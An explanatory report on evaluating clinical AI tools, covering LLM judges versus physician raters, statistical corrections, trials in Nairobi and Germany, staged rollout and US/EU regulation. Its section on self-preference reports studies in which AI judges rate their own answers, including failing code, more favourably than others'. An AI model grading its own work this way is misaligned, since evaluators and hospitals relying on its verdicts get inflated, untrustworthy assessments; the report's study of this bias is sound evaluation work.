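Matching physicians can be a low standard for an AI judge. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, with a kappa of 0.512. Their total scores for the same case differed by an average of 0.235, on a scale where full marks are 1. An AI judge could do as well as these physicians and still be off by more than 0.2 on a typical case. Averaging over many cases partly cancels errors in opposite directions, but it doesn't help a hospital that wants to know whether one particular answer is safe.

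*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) sets an even easier test. Its judge passes if its macro-F1 is no lower than the reviewers' lower quartile, or if its 95% confidence interval includes the reviewers' average. A judge tested on fewer answers is more likely to meet the second condition, because its interval is wider.

Physician disagreement also limits how well any judge can score. HealthBench's physicians disagreed on 22.5% of items, mostly with two physicians per item. A judge that matched both physicians whenever they agreed could match only one when they disagreed, so it would match about 89% of individual votes overall. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore think the HealthBench grader's score of 0.709 partly reflects the limits of the labels. They also point out that easy items dominate the average, and suggest checking the grader separately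 on items where physicians disagree.

Agreement between an AI judge and physicians, like agreement between two physicians, cannot reveal a mistake they share, and it falls if only the judge notices the mistake. The consultation study has a similar problem because it used the specialist's original reply as the standard, so a draft that improved on the specialist's advice could count as discordant. Wu and colleagues warn against assuming that the care given was the best possible.

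They also tested a method that splits each draft into about 25 separate claims, checks each against the specialist's reply and rates the draft concordant if the reply supports at least 80% of them. Its kappa was only 0.40. The specialist's reply did not address 48.9% of the claims. The physicians explained that one or two key claims, such as whether to start a drug, usually decided their verdict, while this method counted every claim equally.

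### Similar agreement, different scores

The GPT-5.1 judge in *ClinConsensus* agreed with two groups of physicians almost as well as the groups agreed with each other. But it marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the physician groups marked 51.0% and 54.3%, so a model would score roughly 14 to 17 percentage points lower with this judge than with the physicians. The developers chose it as their main grader partly because it was strict. That is reasonable for a conservative benchmark, but its scores do not estimate what physicians would give.

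The developers also trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on physicians' decisions. Its macro-F1 was 0.826, higher than the 0.772 between physician groups. They tested it on answers from 11 models whose answers were not in its training data, but split the data by model, not by case. The training data therefore probably included the same cases and criteria with other models' answers, which would make the test easier. On the full benchmark, the two judges agreed on two of the top three models and four of the top five.

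*MeditronFO* (2026) found a similar problem with HealthBench. Its grader, Gemma-4-31B, had a macro-F1 of 0.698 against physicians' labels, compared with 0.672 for the physicians themselves. But when the study used Gemma to regrade a model that OpenAI had already scored with GPT-4.1, the new score was 6.4 points lower on one part of the benchmark and higher on others. No single correction could make the two sets of scores comparable, so graders that pass the usual test of agreement with physicians are not necessarily interchangeable.

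### Checking a judge on one model's answers

Du and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-5.4 mini, with human labels only on outputs from GLM-5. The two matched on 3,685 of 3,864 rubric items. GLM-5 earned about 70% of the available rubric score. If about 70% of the checked items were passes, chance agreement would be about 58% and kappa about 0.89, so the high raw agreement would not be mainly due to one verdict dominating.

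A larger gap is that the labels came from eight trained annotators with backgrounds in AI research, not from physicians. The judge may therefore make the same medical mistakes as the annotators. The judge also scored 13 models besides GLM-5, which was one of the best, and it may be worse at judging the mistakes that weaker models make. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their check covers one model and does not validate the judge for all of them.

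Results from *ClinConsensus* suggest that it matters which model's answers are used to test a judge. Agreement between its two physician groups, measured by macro-F1, was 0.837 for answers from DeepSeek V3.2 but 0.706 for answers from Kimi K2.5. The answers that were harder to grade were often broadly sensible but left details such as emergency thresholds or follow-up plans implicit. A test that used only DeepSeek's answers would include few of these borderline decisions.

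In NOHARM's validation, the difference between kappas of 0.804 and 0.784 is too small to show that the grader is more consistent than a physician. With about 42 options per case, the 1,410 labels would cover only about 33 complete answers, or 11 if the total counts three physicians' labels for the same options, and labels from the same answer are related. But Wu and colleagues replaced the reviewing model with two others and got kappas of 0.816 and 0.801, so the result does not depend on one choice of reviewer.

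### Judges and their own answers

GPT-5.4 mini judged 14 models for PhysAssistBench, including itself. Several studies have tested whether AI judges score their own answers higher than they deserve.

In the German study, five of the AI raters had also answered the questions. Philipp and colleagues compared each rater's verdicts on its own answers with the verdicts that raters from other model families gave those answers. Four of the five marked their own answers correct more often, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. The exception, Qwen3-4B, marked its own answers correct less often, by 4.4 points. In five of six comparisons, raters also favored answers from another model in their family, by 4.0 to 11.5 points.

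The quality of the answers cannot explain these gaps, because both sides judged the same answers. But general leniency might explain part of them, since a rater that accepts too many answers from everyone will also accept too many of its own.

Rankings rule out leniency as an explanation, because even a lenient judge cannot put every answer first. Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing US physicians. The same models then ranked all eight answers to each question, with the names hidden and the order shuffled. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places (interval 1.18 to 1.26). If the other judges placed an answer midway, at 4.5, the model that wrote it would place it at about 3.3.

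The preference persisted without a rubric, and revealing the models' names reduced it by only about 0.09 places. It was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients. One likely reason for the preference is that the same training shapes both a model's answers and its judgments. For example, a model whose training favors one drug will recommend that drug and then rate the recommendation highly. The study compared AI judges only with one another, not with physicians, so it cannot show which rankings were medically better.

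In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested AI judges on tasks with known correct verdicts, such as whether a text contains commas or a piece of code passes a test. Some judges were much more likely to pass a failing output by mistake if they had written it. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failing code about 20 times as often as failing code from unrelated models. Such mistakes were rare, since 97% of GPT-5's verdicts on code were correct, but they show that precise criteria do not remove the bias.

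On HealthBench, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. Criteria that deduct points and those about communication and emergency referrals were especially vulnerable. The HealthBench results are less certain than the one for code, because Pombal and colleagues had no physicians' verdicts for these answers and used the majority vote of five AI judges instead. Some models, including Llama 4 Maverick, graded their own answers more harshly. In the tests of simple instructions, a panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

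A hospital can lower the risk of self-preference by choosing a judge from a developer whose models are not in the comparison. If that is impossible, it can repeat the scoring with a second judge. When a model and the main grader come from the same developer, *JHealthBench-L* reports the model's rank under a second grader as well. NOHARM's grader uses Google's models, but Wu and colleagues report that both Google's and Anthropic's graders rated OpenAI's models highest, so self-preference cannot explain OpenAI's lead.

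### Judges that almost never abstain

Philipp and colleagues let both physicians and AI raters abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two AI raters closest to the physicians, gave a definite verdict on all 19,000 answers. Seven of the nine AI raters abstained on at most 0.51% of answers. The other two abstained more often and agreed least with the physicians.

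An AI judge can score the easy outputs and pass the doubtful ones to a physician only if it marks some outputs as doubtful. The agreement figures leave out abstentions, so they do not show whether it does. The abstention rates do not rule out a useful measure of uncertainty in these models, because the instructions asked about expertise rather than the chance of error. But the hospital would have to test another signal, such as disagreement between two judges, before relying on it to find doubtful outputs.

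### Correcting a judge with a few expert labels

Even a biased judge can be useful if evaluators measure its bias. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023. The judge scores many outputs, experts score a few of them, and the evaluators subtract the average gap between the two:

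corrected rate = judge's rate on all outputs − (judge's rate − experts' rate, on the outputs both scored)

Suppose the hospital collects 1,000 outputs and the judge passes 92% of them. Physicians score 50 of these, chosen at random, and pass 45, or 90%. The judge passes 47 of the same 50, or 94%. The judge's pass rate on this sample is 4 points higher than the physicians', so the corrected rate for all 1,000 outputs is 92% minus 4 points, or 88%.

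This correction needs only the gap, whereas the earlier correction for fallible verdicts needed the judge's sensitivity and specificity. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* shows that the result is unbiased even when the judge is very poor, meaning that over many repeated samples it averages out to the rate the experts would have found if they had judged every output. Any mistake the experts share remains in the corrected result.

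The corrected rate has two sources of uncertainty:

variance = (variance of the judge's verdicts) / 1,000 + (variance of the gap) / 50

Suppose the judge and the physicians disagreed on 4 of the 50 outputs, with the judge passing 3 that the physicians rejected and rejecting 1 that they passed.

1. The judge's verdicts have a variance of 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.0736. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00007.
2. The gap is +1 for three outputs, −1 for one and 0 for the other 46. Its average square is 4/50 = 0.08, and its variance is 0.08 − 0.04² = 0.0784. Dividing by 50 gives 0.00157.
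3. The total is 0.00164, and its square root is a standard error of about 4.1 percentage points.

The 50 expert labels alone would give a standard error of √(0.90 × 0.10/50), or about 4.2 points. To reach 4.1 points without a judge, the physicians would need to label about 55 outputs, so the judge's 1,000 verdicts add only about as much precision as 5 more expert labels. The formula treats the two samples as separate, but their overlap of 50 outputs makes little difference.

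The gain is small because the judge is poor at predicting which outputs the physicians will reject. The variance of the gap, 0.0784, is almost as large as the variance of the physicians' own verdicts, 0.09. A program that passed every output would disagree with the physicians on 5 of the 50 outputs, only one more than this judge. Kappa is only 0.46, despite 92% agreement. More judge verdicts would not help much, since even a million would lower the standard error only to about 4.0 points.

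The method is much more useful when the judge makes fewer mistakes or when the experts' verdicts are more evenly split:

| Experts' pass rate | Disagreements in 50 | Standard error, experts alone | Standard error, corrected | Expert labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 4.2 points | 4.1 points | 55 |
| 90% | 1 | 4.2 points | 2.2 points | 193 |
| 50% | 4 | 7.1 points | 4.3 points | 138 |
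| 50% | 1 | 7.1 points | 2.5 points | 389 |

The correction can even make the estimate slightly less precise. If the physicians labeled 200 of the 1,000 outputs and disagreed with the judge at the same 8% rate, the formula would give a standard error of 2.2 points, compared with 2.1 for the expert labels alone. The sampling error in the judge's scores would outweigh the small gain in precision from using them.

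The hospital also has to measure the gap between the judge's labels and the physicians' on answers from the tool under test. A correction measured on GLM-5's answers could be wrong for GPT-5.4 mini's, especially if GPT-5.4 mini is the judge. To compare two tools, the hospital would need expert labels for both. A random sample of 50 is unlikely to include a rare severe error, so the hospital probably can't use the physicians' labels to check whether the judge would catch one.

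## From test-case scores to patient care

Even if the hospital knew that its tool's pass rate was exactly 90%, it would not know how many patients the tool would help. Suppose physicians consulted the tool for 600 of 1,000 patients. Its advice would be acceptable for 540 of them, but it would usually match what the physician already planned, and might improve the plan for 60. If physicians adopted half of those improvements and also followed 10 of the 60 unacceptable outputs, the tool would make the plans of 30 patients better and those of 10 patients worse. Many of those 40 patients would have had the same outcome under either plan.

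Test cases measure only the 90%. The other numbers are invented, and finding the real ones requires studying clinicians who use the tool and what happens to their patients.

### Physicians with an AI assistant

The randomized study that accompanied NOHARM tested what physicians do with AI advice. Wu and colleagues recruited 101 generalist physicians from academic and community practices across the United States. Each wrote management plans for six of the benchmark's consultation cases, two under each of these conditions:

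- conventional resources, such as internet searches and reference works, but no AI
- a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the top-scoring model on NOHARM at the time under similar instructions
- any resource the physician liked, including AI products

The automated grader then scored the 606 plans with the same rubric used for the AI systems' answers. Plans scored modestly higher under both conditions that allowed AI, but physicians with AI help still scored below many AI systems working alone.

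One reason is that many physicians did not use the GPT-5.4 assistant. It was available for 404 of the plans, but they sent it a message for only 222, and 29 of the 101 physicians never sent one. Those who did wrote an average of 1.8 messages per case. Physicians also left many of the assistant's appropriate suggestions out of their plans. If they had added everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the assistant's own advice, so the physicians were also contributing good ideas that the assistant had missed.

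Physicians who used AI scored much higher than those who did not, but this comparison is less reliable than the one between assigned conditions. Physicians who choose to consult an AI may differ in skill from those who don't, or they may consult it only on certain kinds of cases. Wu and colleagues call the comparison exploratory for this reason.

The study measured written plans, not patient care. A physician who always arranges a follow-up visit may not write it down, and the strict grader would count it as missing. The rubric's options also came from language models, so a good option that none of them generated would score nothing. Both features favor the long, explicit answers that AI systems write, so the finding that AI alone beat assisted physicians is weaker than it looks. They could also explain part of the gain from AI help, if reading a thorough AI answer led physicians to write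 more thorough plans.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can ignore. Clinicians must read a red alert before continuing, but they make every decision themselves.

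Two studies have compared clinicians with and without the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) relied mainly on physicians' ratings of the visit notes. The main outcome of the later trial, "Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care" (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), was what happened to patients. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the trial's main results, epocrates describes its design, and NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) adds details about the raters.

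| | Earlier study | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2025 | January to April | April to July |
| Size | Nearly 40,000 visits, 106 clinicians | 9,691 patients, 103 clinicians |
| Raters | 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya | 6 Kenyan family physicians |
| Ratings with AI | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans |
| Patients with AI | 3.8% not feeling better after 8 days | 2.2% had treatment failure within 14 days |
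| Patients without AI | 4.3% | 2.0% |

Both studies randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without the tool. In both, raters who did not know which clinicians had the tool preferred the care given by those who had it. Neither study found a statistically significant difference in patient outcomes.

The earlier study's figures help explain why. They imply that raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Yet only about 4% of the patients who answered a follow-up call said they were not feeling better. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover even if the doctor prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic or forgets to explain when to come back. Preventing thousands of such errors might therefore change few outcomes within a week or two, though it could still have later benefits, such as slowing antibiotic resistance. The follow-up data were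 also limited, because about 60% of patients did not respond.

The raters agreed poorly about which visits contained errors, with Fleiss' kappas of 0.22 to 0.29, but this does not necessarily invalidate the comparison. If the raters' mistakes were unrelated and equally common in both groups, a kappa of 0.22 for treatment errors would mean that the real improvement was about twice the reported one.

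A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. The largest improvement, a 32% fall in errors, was in history-taking, where better care is hardest to separate from better note-taking. The effect was also larger in the AI graders' ratings than in the physicians'. Treatment errors fell by 21.5% in GPT-4.1's ratings, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. OpenAI made GPT-4.1 and the model behind AI Consult, funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

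The trial's main outcome avoids the problem with notes. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed, for example because the patient died or the symptoms persisted. NPR reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures with AI, but the University of Birmingham reports failure rates of 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, a slight increase. A statistical model that adjusts for differences between clinicians could produce this reversal, but neither NPR nor the university explains it. Both report that the difference was not statistically significant.

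If the two groups were equal in size and patients had independent outcomes, we calculate that the 95% interval for the raw difference would be about 4 fewer to 8 more failures per 1,000 patients with AI. Patients of the same clinician resemble each other, so the correct interval is probably wider. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large benefit or harm, but it cannot rule out a small one. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. By the usual formula, a trial of that size could detect a change of about 2 failures per 1,000.

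### Faster but no more accurate

In March 2025, Prof. Valmed, a language-model tool for physicians, received the European Union's CE mark, which allows its maker to sell it for medical use. In a randomized trial called ALLIANCE, Knitza and colleagues asked 82 physicians at seven institutions in Germany and Norway to diagnose three written cases of rheumatic disease. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that physicians with the tool listed the correct diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases, compared with 35.0% for physicians using their ordinary resources. Physicians with the tool took 94 seconds per case, and the others took 206.

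The physicians had also answered each case before consulting anything. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the tool and from 23.3% to 35.0% without it. If the researchers had tested only the group with the tool, they could easily have credited the software with the 11-point gain. But the control group improved just as much by looking things up in the usual way.

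Physicians' confidence rose by more percentage points than their accuracy after they used the tool. Their average confidence went from 39% to 57%, while the share of diagnoses they got right went from 22% to 33%. The tool alone named the correct diagnosis first in 33.3% of its attempts, so physicians who followed it closely would have repeated its mistakes. Knitza and colleagues found signs of substantial over-reliance.

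The trial used only three cases, so it provides little evidence about rheumatology as a whole. The cases came from published reports, at least two involved rare diseases, and only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists. The trial also does not rule out an effect on accuracy. Physicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 49.2% of cases with the tool and 39.2% without it, and a trial of this size could miss a real difference of ten points. The time saved is a clearer finding, but it would benefit patients only if the physicians used the extra two minutes well and were no more likely to stop at a wrong answer.

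### Stages between test cases and routine use

A hospital can find many of these problems in stages, before exposing most of its patients to them. Penda's experience shows what each stage can reveal.

In silent running, or shadow mode, the tool processes the records of current patients but clinicians do not see its outputs. The hospital can find out how the tool performs on half-finished notes and missing test results, and how many alerts it would produce, but not how clinicians would react to its advice. Penda also ran AI Consult silently for the clinicians in its control group and counted the alerts they would have received.

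The next step is small supervised use, in which a few clinicians see the outputs and a safety team reviews what happens. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases from an early version of AI Consult. One had too little documentation to analyze, and the team found no unsafe output in the other 99. That is reassuring, but by the rule of three, the rate of unsafe advice could still be as high as 3%, or about 12,000 of Penda's 400,000 visits a year. The review was more useful for finding common problems. Clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

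Penda redesigned the tool to run automatically, but new problems appeared when half of its clinicians began using it. Simultaneous requests slowed the responses so much that advice arrived too late, a problem that no test on written cases would have revealed. Some alerts recommended tests that the clinics did not offer. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinicians could see the alerts. Penda then sped up the software, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who did not.

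This timing matters for the randomized trial that comes next. In Korom and colleagues' study, treatment errors fell by only 4.3% in the first month, a difference that could have been due to chance, and by 12.7% afterward. A trial that ended after a month would have tested the tool while the software was slow and users were untrained. A trial that relies on intensive coaching may overstate how much the tool would help in a clinic that adopts it without coaching.

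Monitoring continues for as long as the tool is in use. A hospital can track how often clinicians override the advice, review every report of a patient injured or nearly injured, and repeat a fixed set of test cases whenever the vendor changes the model. It should also check cases in which the tool raises no concern, because a clinician who takes that as approval may stop looking for errors. Physicians found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits in which AI Consult's final treatment check was green.

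Two guidelines list what researchers should report about such studies. DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, covers the small supervised stage. Its list includes the tool's intended use and version, the users and their training, and how the advice appeared on the screen. It also includes how often users disagreed with the tool and why, any errors or harm, and any changes to the tool during the study. TRIPOD-LLM, published in 2025, covers studies of language models in health care, including tests on written cases. Its list includes the exact model and version, the prompts and settings, the dates of the data, and details of the people who judged the outputs, including their qualifications, their instructions and how well they agreed with each other.

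To follow TRIPOD-LLM, the hospital would need to publish the prompt, the rubric and how far physicians A and B agreed. Neither guideline sets a pass mark. A study can report everything on the list and still have tested too few cases, but readers will be able to see that.

### What regulators require

In the United States, some decision support tools need no approval from the Food and Drug Administration. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes certain software from the definition of a medical device, and the FDA's January 2026 guidance explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The law firm summary Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) refers to four criteria. In simplified form, the software must

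- not analyze medical images or signals
- display or analyze medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline
- support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment
- let the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gave one specific recommendation, rather than a list of options, as a device. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the 2026 version says that the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that developers must judge for themselves when a single recommendation is appropriate,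 which leaves the policy's limits unclear. The text may also have changed since its first release on January 6, as Chen's *FDA Clinical Decision Support CDS Guide* (2026) reports that a revised version replaced it on January 29.

A tool that qualifies for the exclusion can reach a hospital without any FDA review of its accuracy, so the hospital's own 50 cases may be the only independent test of the tool. The fourth criterion also rests on the assumption that professionals will examine the reasons for a recommendation. The ALLIANCE physicians' over-reliance, and the errors that primary care physicians missed in AI-drafted messages, suggest that many professionals will not examine those reasons even when they can.

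The FDA is considering a different approach for tools that do count as devices and generate text or other content. In August, it asked for public comments on a discussion paper about them (FDA, 2026). Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* explains that the requirements would depend on how much the tool's output matters to the patient and how independently the tool acts. Before sale, a tool would go through a "competency assessment" loosely modeled on physician training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. The comment period closed on October 19. The discussion paper has no legal force, and Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that it is neither draft nor final guidance.

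In the European Union, software intended for diagnosis or treatment generally needs a CE mark under the medical device rules. Prof. Valmed received its mark before the ALLIANCE trial, so the mark did not depend on showing that physicians diagnose rheumatic diseases better with it. The EU's AI Act adds duties, such as risk management and human oversight, for AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. The act originally set August 2027 as their start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving it to August 2028. A hospital should ask the vendor which date applies.

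### The Coalition for Health AI's thresholds

Buyers can ask for more than the law requires. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group that includes health systems and technology companies, suggests targets for decision support tools in its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*: at least 90% agreement with specialty guidelines, 100% verifiable citations, and hallucinations (invented content) in fewer than 5% of outputs that cite references.

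These numbers are easy to put in a contract but harder to verify. A result of 45 out of 50 is too uncertain to show that a tool meets the 90% threshold. A score of 133 out of 140, or 95%, would put the lower limit of the Wilson interval just above 90%, but even a tool that truly agrees with guidelines 95% of the time would score that high in only about 60% of 140-case tests. If a tool's true rate is exactly 90%, adding cases will not help, because the interval will usually still include lower values.

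Fifty outputs without a hallucination are not quite enough, since the upper limit on the hallucination rate is 5.8%. The hospital would need 59 outputs with no hallucinations, or 93 with exactly one. No sample can prove that 100% of citations are verifiable, but a single fabricated citation shows that the tool misses that target.

The thresholds also need definitions. "90% agreement" could mean 90% of outputs or 90% of individual recommendations. If each output contains ten recommendations and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing with the guideline, about 35% of outputs will agree on all ten (0.9^10). The definitions also need to cover which guideline applies when two conflict, and whether an output counts as agreeing if its contents are correct but it omits a necessary test.

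A tool that agrees with guidelines can still be unsafe. The 10% of its advice that disagrees could consist of sensible exceptions for unusual patients or of dangerous doses. CHAI recommends that clinicians rate potential harm but sets no benchmark for it, so each hospital has to choose its own limit for severe errors. CHAI also sets no benchmark for overrides on safety grounds and advises tracking the trend instead. That is reasonable, because a low override rate can mean either good advice or inattentive clinicians. Meeting the three numerical thresholds would show that a tool's advice is well sourced, but trials would still have to show whether it helps patients.

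### Trials first, or the cost of waiting

The case for requiring trials before routine use rests on results like those from Nairobi and ALLIANCE. In Nairobi, experts in two studies rated care with AI Consult as better, but patients did not measurably benefit. In ALLIANCE, a certified tool raised physicians' confidence without making them more accurate than their colleagues. Test cases could not have predicted either result. A tool's effects are also much harder to measure once every clinician has it, because no comparison group is left and no single clinician would notice one extra treatment failure in every 500 patients.

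The opposing argument is that waiting to use these tools also harms patients. In the NOHARM cases, giving no advice had more potential for severe harm than following the advice of any AI system tested. NPR describes a four-month-old boy who came to a Penda clinic with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold until AI Consult prompted her to check his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist available, and the tool costs 4 cents per patient.

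Trials are also slow compared with AI development. By the time the results of the Penda trial of GPT-4o appeared, the NOHARM physicians had already used GPT-5.4. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterward.

"No advice" is a poor comparison, however, because the patients behind the NOHARM cases had a doctor who could look things up and was already writing to a specialist. A single rescued child is strong evidence that the tool can help, but it doesn't show how often alerts distract clinicians from something more important. Newer models still need trials, because physicians can ignore good advice or accept bad advice from any model. Either effect would be hard to detect by monitoring without a comparison group.

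A hospital can avoid much of the conflict between testing a tool and putting it to use by randomizing the rollout. Penda gave AI Consult to half of its clinicians and compared the two groups, while patients of the clinicians who had the tool were already receiving any benefit it offered. A randomized rollout suits a tool that has passed silent running and a supervised pilot, and whose advice a clinician can check. It would be much harder to justify for software that prescribes on its own.

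The hospital could give its tool to a randomly chosen half of its physicians for six months and to the rest afterward. This trial would probably have too few patients to detect a change in deaths, but it could measure how often physicians consult the tool, which advice they reject and whether their prescriptions change. Hospitals that used the same tool and outcome measures could pool their results. Penda alone has about 400,000 visits a year, so a large health system could run even a trial of 139,000 people.
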